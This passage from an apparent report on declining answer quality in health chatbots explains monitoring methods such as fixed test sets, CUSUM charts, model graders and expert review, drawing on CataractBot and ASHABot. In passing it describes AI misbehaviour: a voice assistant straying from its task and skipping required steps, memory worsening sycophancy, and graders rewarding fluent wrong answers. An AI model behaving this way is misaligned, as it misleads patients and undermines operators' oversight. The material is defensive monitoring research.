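Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and models still gave it often. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the referrals were generally more forceful for more urgent questions. The loss of disclaimers may therefore matter less than the fall to 0.97% suggests, though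 it still matters to a patient who can't afford the visit.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers became less common. On medical images, more accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers, so an operator that tracked only accuracy might have recorded an improvement.

### Documents that age or contradict each other

Many health chatbots look up documents before they answer, and those documents go out of date. Suppose a hospital has a leaflet that tells patients not to eat or drink from midnight before an operation. It later adds a leaflet that allows clear fluids until two hours beforehand, but doesn't remove the old one. Retrieval software typically looks for text that resembles the question, so it may return either leaflet.

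One patient may get the old rule and go thirsty for no reason, while another gets the new one. A third may get a blend of the two rules and be told she can eat light food until two hours before surgery, which neither leaflet allows and which could make her inhale food under anaesthetic. The chatbot could cite a real hospital leaflet in all three cases. In the experiment with physicians described earlier, citations made people much less likely to resist wrong advice.

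A growing store can also crowd out useful documents. Saint-Luc's software limits how much text it adds, so a long, mostly irrelevant report could take the space needed for a short note about a new allergy. Adding more expert knowledge may not help, because experts can contradict one another, as they did in CataractBot, a chatbot for people having cataract surgery.

### When the model receives its own earlier judgement

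A chatbot with memory also receives its own earlier text, such as previous replies or stored notes about the user. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a model's earlier judgement affects its next one. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to build 6,580 snapshots of measurements such as oxygen levels and breathing rate, with up to four per patient during the first 24 hours. At each snapshot, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

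Excluding each patient's first snapshot, which has no earlier assessment, leaves 4,580 comparisons. In the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier assessment increased the error in 46.2% of comparisons, reduced it in 30.3% and made no difference in the rest. The average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points in all eight models the researchers tested. They found a similar pattern when the main model predicted which patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure.

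To check that the earlier assessment was the cause, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data the same and changed only the previous risk estimate given to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. A warning in the prompt that the earlier assessment might be inaccurate or outdated slightly reduced the old estimate's influence on the new one, but increased the average error.

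The researchers got better results by using the earlier assessment only when changes in the patient's measurements supported its effect on the estimate. However, the more reliable version of this rule used the earlier assessment in fewer than 6% of cases, and even then it was no more accurate on average than ignoring that assessment.

A chatbot's memory could cause similar errors. Suppose the chatbot concludes in March that a man's palpitations are probably due to anxiety, and stores that conclusion. In May he writes that he now gets breathless on the stairs. If the stored conclusion has the same effect as the earlier assessments did in the experiment, the chatbot may be too quick to attribute the breathlessness to anxiety as well.

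An alarming note could be just as troublesome. The main model generally reacted more strongly to worsening measurements than to comparable improvements, so a chatbot might keep treating a symptom as dangerous after it had cleared up. That would give someone who keeps seeking reassurance another reason to ask again. OpenAI has also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

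The models read measurements from old hospital records, and no patient talked to them or received their estimates. The main model was also poor at the task to begin with, barely better than chance at telling which patients were at higher risk. Models that predict well might be influenced less by their earlier assessments. None of the eight models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### Departures within a conversation

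Answers can also get worse within a single conversation. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to a voice assistant called ARC over three days. ARC ran six types of session, each with a goal and a set of required steps. In a mental-health check-in, for example, it was supposed to ask about mood and anxiety without giving advice.

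The researchers found 214 episodes, across 160 of 449 sessions, in which ARC departed from its intended task. Just over half of the episodes included something that the session type did not allow. Departures were generally rare at the start, and in four of the six session types they peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through. The rise was clearest in physical wellness sessions, where departures went from 3% of ARC's turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% at the peak. The average session lasted only six minutes.

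The count is rough because it relies on a language model's labels. In a check of 12 sessions, the model found only 15 of the 30 turns that human annotators identified as departures, although it raised no false alarms. It agreed only weakly with a human on another set of sessions. The researchers treat the results on departures as exploratory and did not test the timing pattern formally. A three-day study also can't show whether ARC would have got worse over weeks.

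### Why fluent wording hides the fall

ARC's omissions were a bigger problem than its departures, and they were easy to miss. The physical-wellness sessions included only about 54% of the required components from established interventions, such as helping the person make an action plan, yet the conversations could still be coherent. Participants rated ARC as useful and felt it tailored its conversations to them, although its replies reflected their individual details only modestly.

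A chatbot can write just as smoothly from an outdated leaflet as from a current one. Listeners can notice when a person who is unsure of the facts hesitates or looks something up, but a chatbot's wording often gives no sign that its answer may be wrong.

Omissions are especially hard to notice because the reader has to know what the answer should have included. The woman on sertraline had no reason to look for a sentence about tapering. She also could not tell that the answer had got worse, because she never saw the one the chatbot would have given her two months earlier.

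### Changes in live services

The release audit, the intensive-care study and the disclaimer counts all used prepared questions or old records, so they show how answers can get worse but not how often patients receive worse ones. None of the studies here measured whether a live health chatbot became less accurate over months of ordinary use.

There is better evidence that consumer chatbots change without notice. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same political questions twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, through the interfaces ordinary users see. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, giving a confidence rating and a short comment for each. The study found three notable changes.

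| Chatbot | What the user could see | How the answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, from 27 September | Renamed and rearranged options | Comments were about three to four times longer, and average confidence on presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, on six days | Nothing, unless they asked the model how recent its knowledge was | Comments were about 16% longer, and the reforms received lower scores |
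| Claude Opus 5, on five days in one week | Nothing | Many more actions received a score of zero, and confidence fell by about half a point |

The Mistral change coincided with a move to a new version of the service. Vasilyev could not establish what caused the other two. The scores were political judgements with no agreed right answer, so the changes were not necessarily for the worse. The chatbots were fairly stable. Except for Mistral, a chatbot's scores for the same presidential action, given 25 days apart, usually differed less than scores from two companies' chatbots on the same day.

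Something similar may have happened with health chatbots. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, chatbots' refusals to recommend a remedy clustered around particular dates. The researchers think changes to the chatbots explain this better than the health complaints they asked about. If a health chatbot gave worse advice for five days and then recovered, as Opus 5's scores shifted and then returned to their usual level, a monthly test would probably miss it, even though patients had received the worse advice.

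## How operators detect a fall in quality

The main ways to detect a fall in quality are to rerun a fixed set of test questions, have experts grade a random sample of live answers, have another model grade them, and watch indirect signs such as complaints. More frequent tests would help an operator catch a fall that lasts only a few days. But the operator also has to look at the answers that real users receive, because a test covers only the questions someone thought to include.

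### Rerunning a fixed set of questions

The operator writes a set of questions, agrees with clinicians on what a correct answer to each must contain, and stores the chatbot's results as a baseline. It then asks the same questions after every change to the model, instructions or documents. It also needs to ask them on a regular schedule, because a supplier may change a rented model without saying so. The questions should go through the same steps as a patient's, including any document search, or the test will cover only part of the system. The wording of answers varies by chance, so it helps to ask each question several times.

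Comparing results question by question is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose a chatbot gets 270 of 300 questions right before an update and 261 of the same 300 right after it, with 12 answers going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. If the two scores had come from different questions, the drop from 90% to 87% could easily be chance. The question-by-question comparison also identifies the 12 new errors, which a pharmacist can examine first.

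A fixed set of test questions misses changes in what users ask, and its answer key can go out of date. The set also loses value if the operator keeps adjusting the chatbot's instructions until it passes, or if the questions end up in a model's training data. Either could raise the score without improving the answers patients get, so the operator should keep some of the questions private and use them only for final checks.

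### The forced-choice panel

Free-text answers take time to grade. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) proposed a quicker test that forces the model to choose between two options. The idea comes from hospital laboratories, which regularly run control samples through their machines to check that the readings haven't shifted.

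In each of 190 trials, ChatGPT 5.4 had to imagine two things as solids of the same size, choose the harder one and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Ten items were materials, from marshmallow to steel. The other five were concepts that come up in sensitive conversations: life, kindness, silence, justice and death. A trial could pair a concept with a material, such as justice with window glass.

Harada turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. It gives each item a strength, and the probability that item A beats item B is A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength). On a scale where marshmallow is 0 and steel is 100, kindness scored 14, justice 76 and death 87. When Harada repeated 64 of the pairs, ChatGPT chose the same winner every time.

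An operator would store these scores, rerun the panel after an update and ask clinicians to investigate if a score changed too much. Harada has not shown that this works, because the ChatGPT trials all took place in one session on 25 March 2026 and could not reveal drift after an update. The panel did detect other differences. Changing the prompt's broader framing reversed three of 36 choices, although changing only its style or language reversed none. A model on a local computer was consistent in only 58 of the 64 repeated pairs, and it ranked a polycarbonate sheet above steel. But two different models are probably easier to tell apart than two versions of the same one.

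The scores are also less precise than they look. ChatGPT's choices fitted a single ranking perfectly, so the order of the items is fixed, but the distances between their scores depend heavily on the fitting method. In an earlier pilot, silence scored 50 instead of 21, and life scored 25 instead of 6. The pilot may have been set up differently, but an operator would need to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed before deciding how large a change should cause concern.

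The bigger problem is the scores' relevance to safety. Harada calls hardness an artificial metaphor and says that a shift in the scores wouldn't prove that answers had become unsafe. A model could also go on rating death just below steel for hardness and still tell the woman on sertraline to stop her tablets at once. Harada suggests that future panels use scales such as urgency, which clinicians would help define. If a chatbot began to rank a child's double dose of paracetamol as less urgent than mild sunburn, a clinician would recognise the danger.

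### Expert grading of a random sample

The operator can check the quality of live answers by drawing a random sample each week, removing identifying details and having clinicians grade the answers against written criteria. The sample has to be random because answers that users or filters have flagged would give a misleading error rate. The clinicians shouldn't know which version of the model wrote an answer, since they might expect a new version to be better. Grading 200 answers at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.

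Operators are most likely to miss a fall in quality on rare topics. If one answer in 200 is about stopping a medicine, a weekly sample of 200 will contain about one. The operator can sample more of these answers, but it then has to weight the results by each topic's share of traffic. Suppose medication questions make up 10% of traffic, and experts find eight errors in 100 medication answers and one in 100 others. The simple average is 4.5%, but the error rate across all traffic is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%.

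Graders who see only one answer may also lack the context that makes it dangerous, such as an ulcer the user mentioned a month ago. Experts miss some errors themselves, so the measured error rate is too low.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Weekly error counts vary a lot by chance. If 2% of answers are wrong, a weekly sample of 200 answers contains four errors on average, but about one week in nine will have seven or more. An operator that investigated every such week would start five or six needless investigations a year. If it waited for a much worse week, it could overlook a modest but lasting rise in the error rate.

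A cumulative-sum chart, which Page introduced in 1954, deals with this by adding up the evidence from one answer to the next. The operator chooses a normal error rate, p0, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, p1. It starts the total at zero and updates it after each graded answer:

- If the answer is wrong, add ln(p1/p0).
- If the answer is right, add ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is a negative number.
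- If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- If the total reaches the threshold h, raise an alarm.

Suppose p0 is 2% and p1 is 4%. A wrong answer is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the total. A right answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.021. About 34 right answers therefore cancel out one wrong answer. Resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero prevents months of good results from hiding a later decline.

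While the error rate stays at 2%, the average step is downwards and the total stays near zero. If the rate doubles to 4%, 200 graded answers raise the total by an average of

200 × (0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206) ≈ 1.6 a week.

With h set at 4.6, the alarm comes after roughly three weeks. False alarms would occur about once every 90 weeks, by a standard approximation.

Grading fewer answers saves experts time but means a fall in quality takes longer to detect. If the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% means 200 extra wrong answers every week until someone notices.

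| Answers graded per week | Average weekly rise in the total | Approximate time to alarm | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | 3 weeks | 600 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 6 weeks | 1,200 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 12 weeks | 2,300 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 29 weeks | 5,800 |

An operator that can get only 50 answers graded a week could halve h to 2.3 and cut the wait to about six weeks, but it would then get about two false alarms a year instead of one every seven years. *KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off with models that predict disease risk. In 48 simulated runs, doubling the alarm threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it roughly doubled the average delay, from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods, and raised the number of missed shifts from seven to ten.

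The chart also depends on the choice of p1. If the error rate rose only to 3%, the chart above would take about seven weeks on average to raise an alarm, while a jump to 10% would trigger one within days. Gomon (2022) warns in *CGR-CUSUM* that a poor choice can cause false alerts or long delays, and proposes a version that doesn't require the operator to specify the expected rise. It is for monitoring medical procedures, and the test data included a Dutch register of joint replacements.

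Getting p0 wrong is just as troublesome. In simulations from *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), the false-alarm rate reached its target only as the clean baseline data grew. An operator that finds four errors in 200 answers may set p0 at 2%, but the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 5%. If it was already 4%, the alarm would probably sound within weeks even though the error rate hadn't changed.

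Experts should grade the chatbot's answer, not the patient's later outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that clinicians' responses to an algorithm can change outcomes, so a monitoring chart that ignores this may raise too many or too few alarms. For example, if a chatbot told a man with chest pain to call an ambulance and prompt treatment prevented a heart attack, his records would make the good advice look like a false alarm.

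### Grading by another model

A language model can grade 10,000 answers a week, which is more than experts can read. The operator gives it each question and answer, the grading criteria and preferably the current medical guidance. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026), Hudson, James and colleagues trained models on 1,876 discharge summaries that clinicians had graded, checked the models on summaries they had held back, and then applied them to 107,000 more. A chatbot operator could use the same steps.

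Automated graders often agree with experts, though not consistently. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such graders. Thirteen reported a rate of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The rate can also depend on how researchers define agreement. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

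High agreement can also be meaningless when errors are rare. If 98% of answers are right, a grader that approves everything will agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time and never find an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and is read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. In one study in the review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. An operator should also measure how many wrong answers the grader catches and how many correct answers it flags by mistake.

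Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. If the chatbot's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of flagged answers rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%. A cumulative-sum chart based on these flags needs about 2,100 graded answers to detect the change, nearly four times as many as a chart based on perfect grades. But the chatbot produces that many in a day and a half, so the automated grader would still detect the change much sooner than experts who read 200 a week.

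That advantage depends on the grader's error rates staying the same. If a supplier's update made the grader wrongly flag 6.7% of correct answers instead of 5%, it would flag 8.4% of all answers, the same share as if the chatbot's error rate had doubled. If the grader became more lenient, it could hide a real decline. Li and colleagues report that small changes to a grader's prompt can alter how strictly it marks. Even an unchanged grader can become less accurate if it keeps applying criteria that newer medical guidance has replaced.

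To check for this, the operator can keep a set of answers that experts have graded and regularly rerun the grader on them. Since those answers don't change, a consistent shift in the grader's scores must come from the grader or its instructions. The experts need to update their grades when guidance changes. They also need to grade some recent answers, because a grader that was accurate on last year's short replies may be less accurate on longer ones.

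Some errors are hard for any automated grader to catch. If the grader and the chatbot come from the same family of models, they may lack the same information, so the grader may mark the chatbot's typical mistakes as correct. OpenAI's models served as graders in 90 of the 134 studies. An operator whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model should consider a grader from a different supplier. Graders may also give high scores to factually wrong answers because they are fluent or sound confident. For the question about stopping sertraline, a criterion such as "tells the user to reduce the dose gradually with the prescriber's help" would be safer than asking whether the answer is good.

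*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recommends frequent screening by an automated grader, human review of the cases it flags, and regular human checks of the grader itself, which the paper calls auditing the auditor. An operator that follows this advice should have experts read some unflagged answers too, or it won't find out what the grader misses.

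### Complaints, edits and "I don't know"

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators often don't know the right answer to compare a live system's output with, so they use indirect measures. For a health chatbot, these include complaints, answer length, response time and how often the chatbot says it doesn't know. These measures cost little and cover every conversation.

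Some faults show up in these measures within hours. If a hospital moves its leaflets to a new server and the chatbot can no longer find them, "I don't know" answers might jump from 3% to 15% in an afternoon. But if the chatbot answers from the model's general knowledge instead, that rate won't change, even though patients no longer get the hospital's own advice. A fall in "I don't know" answers is also ambiguous, because the chatbot may have better documents or may be guessing more. Whether the rate rises or falls, the operator should grade some of the affected answers before deciding what the change means.

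Complaints and popularity seem to be poor guides to accuracy. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined the top 1,000 "MedGPTs", medical chatbots available on the web, and found that their scores for made-up content barely correlated with their number of conversations or their reviews. The scores came from automated measures, whose errors could have hidden a weak link. Very few people give feedback anyway. At an academic medical centre with a language model in its patient records, only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback (*Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, 2026), and they may not have been typical.

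When clinicians use the answers, the operator can also measure how much they edit them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management* describes a hospital study by Small and colleagues in which a language model's summaries needed fewer edits than physicians' summaries. Attending physicians rated the model's summaries as more complete but also more prone to invented content. An operator that treated fewer edits as proof of better quality would have missed that risk.

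### Monitoring shared capabilities

Kellogg and colleagues argue that monitoring each task separately suits older medical algorithms but not language models. A traditional algorithm learns one task, such as predicting sepsis, from a particular group of patients. Its performance is likely to decline as the patients change, so it makes sense to monitor that task. A language model wasn't trained for a specific clinical task or population, and a hospital may use it for dozens of tasks that rely on the same general abilities. A weakness in one ability may therefore affect all of them but appear in separate monitoring as only a few scattered errors in each.

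One proposal is to monitor the model's abilities rather than each task separately. A preliminary list has ten abilities, including summarising, translating, clinical reasoning and deciding when to refuse a request. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions for patients. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task. Staff have to combine the reports of these omissions to see that they happen when the input is too long. One fix then helps all three tasks.

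Combining results across tasks can reveal a fall in quality that is hard to detect in any one task. Suppose three teams each run a task with a normal error rate of 2%, and experts find seven errors in 200 answers for each task. A result at least that bad would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so none of the three teams would have much reason to worry. Together, the tasks have 21 errors in 600 answers, and a result at least that bad would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

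Combining tasks can also make a fault harder to see. If the discharge instructions had 12 errors and the other tasks had the usual four each, the discharge result alone would occur by chance roughly 1 time in 1,000, but the combined result, 20 errors in 600, would occur about 1 time in 50. The operator should therefore check both the combined and the separate figures, which gives up some of the savings that make the proposal attractive.

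Kellogg and colleagues present no data, so nobody has shown that their approach finds problems sooner or misses fewer. The approach assumes that tasks which use the same ability tend to get worse together. This is plausible when the model itself changes, but less so when one team edits its instructions or lets its documents go out of date. The researchers acknowledge that a fault may lie in the software around the model and that a fix for one task may not work for another. They also say that error thresholds and testing frequency still need defining, and that some very high-risk uses will need their own monitoring. A chatbot that gives patients advice on medicines without professional review would surely be one of these uses.

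### Monitoring in hospitals

There is little published evidence on monitoring medical AI in live use, and even less on monitoring language models. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 628 unique database records, but only 18 studies met their criteria, and only a few of those followed a system in live use. Most of this direct evidence came from radiology and from high-income countries. The researchers classed the studies that tested language models as evidence about safety before deployment, so none of them showed that live monitoring of such a model works.

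The review's search ended in February 2026 and left out preprints, company documents and hospitals' own monitoring reports, so some hospitals may be doing more than the review found. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. These figures cover all kinds of AI. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that reports on language models in hospitals come largely from vendors and that there are few large independent evaluations.

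At the academic medical centre where 1.6% of users gave feedback, researchers used that feedback to train a separate model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. They tested it on four and a half months of later feedback. Given one rejected and one accepted answer, it would assign the rejected one a higher risk of rejection about 72% of the time. Its predictions were better when it used details such as the user's department and profession than when it used the wording of the question alone. A hospital could use such a model to choose which answers experts should read first. But the model learned from what users disliked, so it may be no better than they are at recognising a wrong answer that looks right.

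*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how a team used 107 comments from clinicians to improve an AI system built into electronic patient records. The team rewrote prompts, changed parts of the software and switched to a speech-to-text provider that was better at recognising who was speaking. Complaints about statements attributed to the wrong person then fell. Error reports made up 78.6% of the feedback in September and 30.0% in December, when 45.0% of comments were positive.

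The fixes probably helped, but these percentages measure the mix of comments, not the share of outputs that were wrong. The mix could also improve if frustrated clinicians stopped commenting or got used to the remaining errors. Grading random samples of outputs in September and December would have helped the team rule out these explanations.

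## How expert review works and where it fails

Grading a sample of answers shows an operator how often its chatbot is wrong, but only after patients have read them. Some operators instead have a professional check every answer and correct the bad ones while a correction may still help the patient. A well-documented example is CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India. Researchers at Microsoft built it with the hospital in 2023, using GPT-4. Its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the people who checked its answers faced problems that a better model won't solve.

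### One question through CataractBot

Suppose a patient asks when she can wash her hair after surgery, the question that Ho and Jain, in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, use to demonstrate the system. Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues (2024), in *CataractBot*, describe the steps that follow:

1. The software finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. The patient receives it in about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. In the demonstration, the answer is three days.
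2. The surgeon who will operate on her receives the question, the answer, her basic details and the documents cited. He can tap "Yes", "No" or "Send to Patient Coordinator". Coordinators check answers about logistics, such as appointments and insurance.
3. If he taps "Yes", the question mark becomes a green tick. If he taps "No", it becomes a red cross, and a message asks her to wait for a correction.
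4. He types the correction in shorthand. GPT-4 combines it with the original answer and sends her a polite message, with a green tick, telling her to wait two weeks. He doesn't see this final version.
5. If he hasn't replied within three hours, a second doctor also receives the question. After six hours both get a reminder, and lists of overdue questions follow at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m.
6. At 8 p.m. a senior surgeon receives a spreadsheet of corrections and decides which to add to the hospital's documents, editing them if necessary. The software adds them overnight, and GPT-4 gives them priority over older documents.

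The patient could easily wash her hair between the first step and the fourth. The hospital accepted this risk because its staff expected that patients who had to wait for an answer would keep phoning or search online.

### The 24-week deployment

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes the hospital's use of the system from December 2023 to May 2024. Staff signed up 550 patients and relatives, 318 of whom sent a total of 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two coordinators checked the answers. Verification took 160 minutes on average.

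| | Medical questions | Logistical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent for review | 1,268 | 529 |
| "I don't know" replies | 9.30% | 23.25% |
| Escalated to a second expert | 51.74% | 69.00% |
| Approved, of those the experts judged | 84.52% | 69.46% |
| Left unverified | 1.26% | 25.14% |

Experts approved 65.60% of answers in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four, but better answers are only one possible reason for the increase.

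Experts left a quarter of the logistical answers unverified, largely because so many people asked about their schedule on the day before surgery. The chatbot couldn't see the hospital's bookings, so coordinators had to answer these questions repeatedly, and they couldn't add their replies to the shared documents to save work later. Experts marked about 12% of all unverified answers as wrong but never corrected them, so by this count around 18 users learned only that their answer was wrong. The later journal article, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), gives slightly lower counts of unverified answers, but the difference between the two kinds of question is just as clear.

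The approval figure for medical answers includes 32 "I don't know" replies that doctors marked as accurate and complete, according to the journal article's counts. Patients who received these replies saw a green tick but did not get an answer. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because the chatbot had no access to the patient's records and was right not to guess. Others may have come from doctors who tapped "Yes" without reading closely.

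Doctors also sent the coordinators some questions that they were supposed to answer themselves. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 questions that experts had redirected as misclassified and found that the chatbot had classified all 60 correctly. Doctors had redirected easy medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery. That may be a reasonable way to divide the work, but a patient who believes her surgeon checked these answers would be mistaken.

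Sometimes the doctors disagreed. One approved an answer saying that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, while another corrected it to two weeks. The senior surgeon added the correction to the documents, but the chatbot then gave patients varying answers of "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting these to match their own preferences. When a question has no single right answer, more review can make the advice less consistent. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest keeping separate entries for each doctor, so that each patient gets the same advice from the chatbot as from their own surgeon.

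### What the tick and the cross did to trust

In the earlier pilot, 19 patients and 30 relatives used CataractBot between November 2023 and January 2024. Ramjee and colleagues interviewed many of them and found that verification was a key reason people used the chatbot and believed it. One relative said "the trust only came when I saw the green tick mark".

However, four participants said they trusted the chatbot's unchecked answers less after seeing a doctor overrule it. In one case, the chatbot had warned that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous, and the doctor replied that it was completely fine. Experts rejected 29.4% of the chatbot's answers in the pilot, so more caution towards unchecked answers was probably justified. Hiding corrections might keep trust scores higher, but it would also remove one of the few ways for patients to learn how often the chatbot is wrong.

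The green tick can mislead users. It meant that an expert had approved the answer or supplied a correction, but the expert never saw the final wording of a corrected answer. Sachdeva and colleagues checked 60 corrected answers from the larger deployment and found that GPT-4 had incorporated every correction properly, so the risk was probably small. WhatsApp also showed a green tick beside the hospital's name to confirm that the account was genuine. Nobody in the pilot is reported to have confused the two ticks, but an operator could easily prevent such confusion by using a different symbol.

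### A fast unchecked answer or a slow checked one

CataractBot gives patients an immediate answer that a doctor checks later, but some people needed the checked answer sooner. One patient's relative pointed out that if eye drops are due every two hours and the doctor takes longer than that to confirm the dose, "the purpose is defeated". Others were happy to wait because they knew the doctors were busy, and several barely noticed the delay.

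Waiting for a doctor to approve every medical answer would have delayed 1,268 answers by more than two and a half hours on average. Doctors mostly corrected answers by adding information, often where the chatbot had replied "I don't know". Only about 8% of their corrections to medical answers were factual, or roughly 15 in 24 weeks, and many of these reflected a doctor's preference. For routine questions about cataract surgery, it was therefore probably better to send answers before review. The case for doing so would be weaker if the missing information included a warning like the one about tapering sertraline.

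An operator can make this choice separately for each topic. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *a* the share of users who act before a correction arrives, and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch. Waiting is better on average when

*e* × *a* × *c* × harm of acting on a wrong answer > harm of waiting.

The case for making users wait for expert review is weaker when reviewers miss more errors. Suppose 4% of answers are wrong, half of users would act on an answer at once, and reviewers catch every error. Waiting is then worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer is more than 50 times as bad as the delay. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, it has to be more than 100 times as bad.

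A three-hour wait does very little harm to someone who wants to stop an antidepressant, and the chatbot can tell her to keep taking it in the meantime. But someone who has taken a double dose of insulin needs an emergency number immediately and can't wait for either kind of review. Ramjee and colleagues suggest showing only verified answers for high-risk uses such as cancer treatment. They did not compare the two designs, so it is unclear how many patients would give up and search elsewhere.

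### When only the hard questions reach an expert

The researchers adapted the same software for community health workers in Rajasthan, who visit families at home after only a few weeks of initial training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 20 workers and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise them. The supervisors were already overstretched, so they received only the questions the chatbot had answered with "I don't know". At least three of them had to agree before the worker got an answer.

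In 107 days, the chatbot couldn't answer 264 clinical questions, and the supervisors agreed on answers to only 19 of them. Those answers took almost 59 hours on average, and by then the workers had usually found the information elsewhere. Supervisors ignored most of the requests. Some found the questions too basic, and others couldn't tell whether a question about a dose concerned the mother or the baby and had no way to ask. They also feared leaving a record of their responses. One worried that everyone would find out she didn't know something, and most preferred to ignore a question rather than admit they didn't know the answer.

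The larger weakness is that no supervisor received the other 1,348 clinical answers. In a test before the trial, 9 of the 299 answers in which the chatbot offered information were inaccurate. At the same 3% error rate, about 40 wrong answers in the trial would have reached health workers without going to a supervisor, because the chatbot hadn't identified them as needing review. The true number may have been lower, since the research team monitored the conversations and had corrected some of the errors found in the test.

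Meanwhile, the workers themselves checked the chatbot's answers less often as those answers proved reliable. At first, they had tested it with questions they could already answer and compared its replies with handbooks or a doctor's advice. They said that if the chatbot and their supervisor disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot.

They may sometimes have been right to do so. The most active worker thought iron tablets should be taken at night after food, whereas the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. Her supervisor agreed with her, but Ramjee and colleagues judged the chatbot's answer to be correct. An expert can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and an operator that logs every correction as a chatbot error won't detect when this happens.

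In their undated talk, Ho and Jain say both systems have since grown. By then, CataractBot was running at three hospitals, where more than 3,000 patients had used it over 9 to 12 months and more than 20 doctors were verifying answers. More than 11,000 health workers had used ASHABot, and a third chatbot, OncoBot, served patients having surgery for head and neck cancer. These figures come from the developers and measure use, so they don't show whether review became faster or caught more errors.

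Other projects use experts only to prepare the material. For a menstrual-health chatbot in Pakistan, a gynaecologist curated the documents, but no expert approved individual answers. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 13 women who tried it for two weeks often compared its replies with Google or asked other people. That works only as long as users keep checking, and the health workers in Rajasthan checked less often over time.

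### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias arises here because a doctor reviewing a draft tends to check whether anything in it looks wrong, which makes omissions easy to miss. Without a draft, she would have to recall what the patient needs to know. CataractBot made approval easier than rejection, since "Yes" took one tap and "No" meant writing a correction. It also showed doctors the source documents to increase their trust in the answers, but citations can make physicians less likely to resist wrong advice.

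Researchers can measure the bias by planting errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary-care physicians answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average and sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The sample was small and the messages were simulated, but the task closely resembles what a chatbot's reviewers do.

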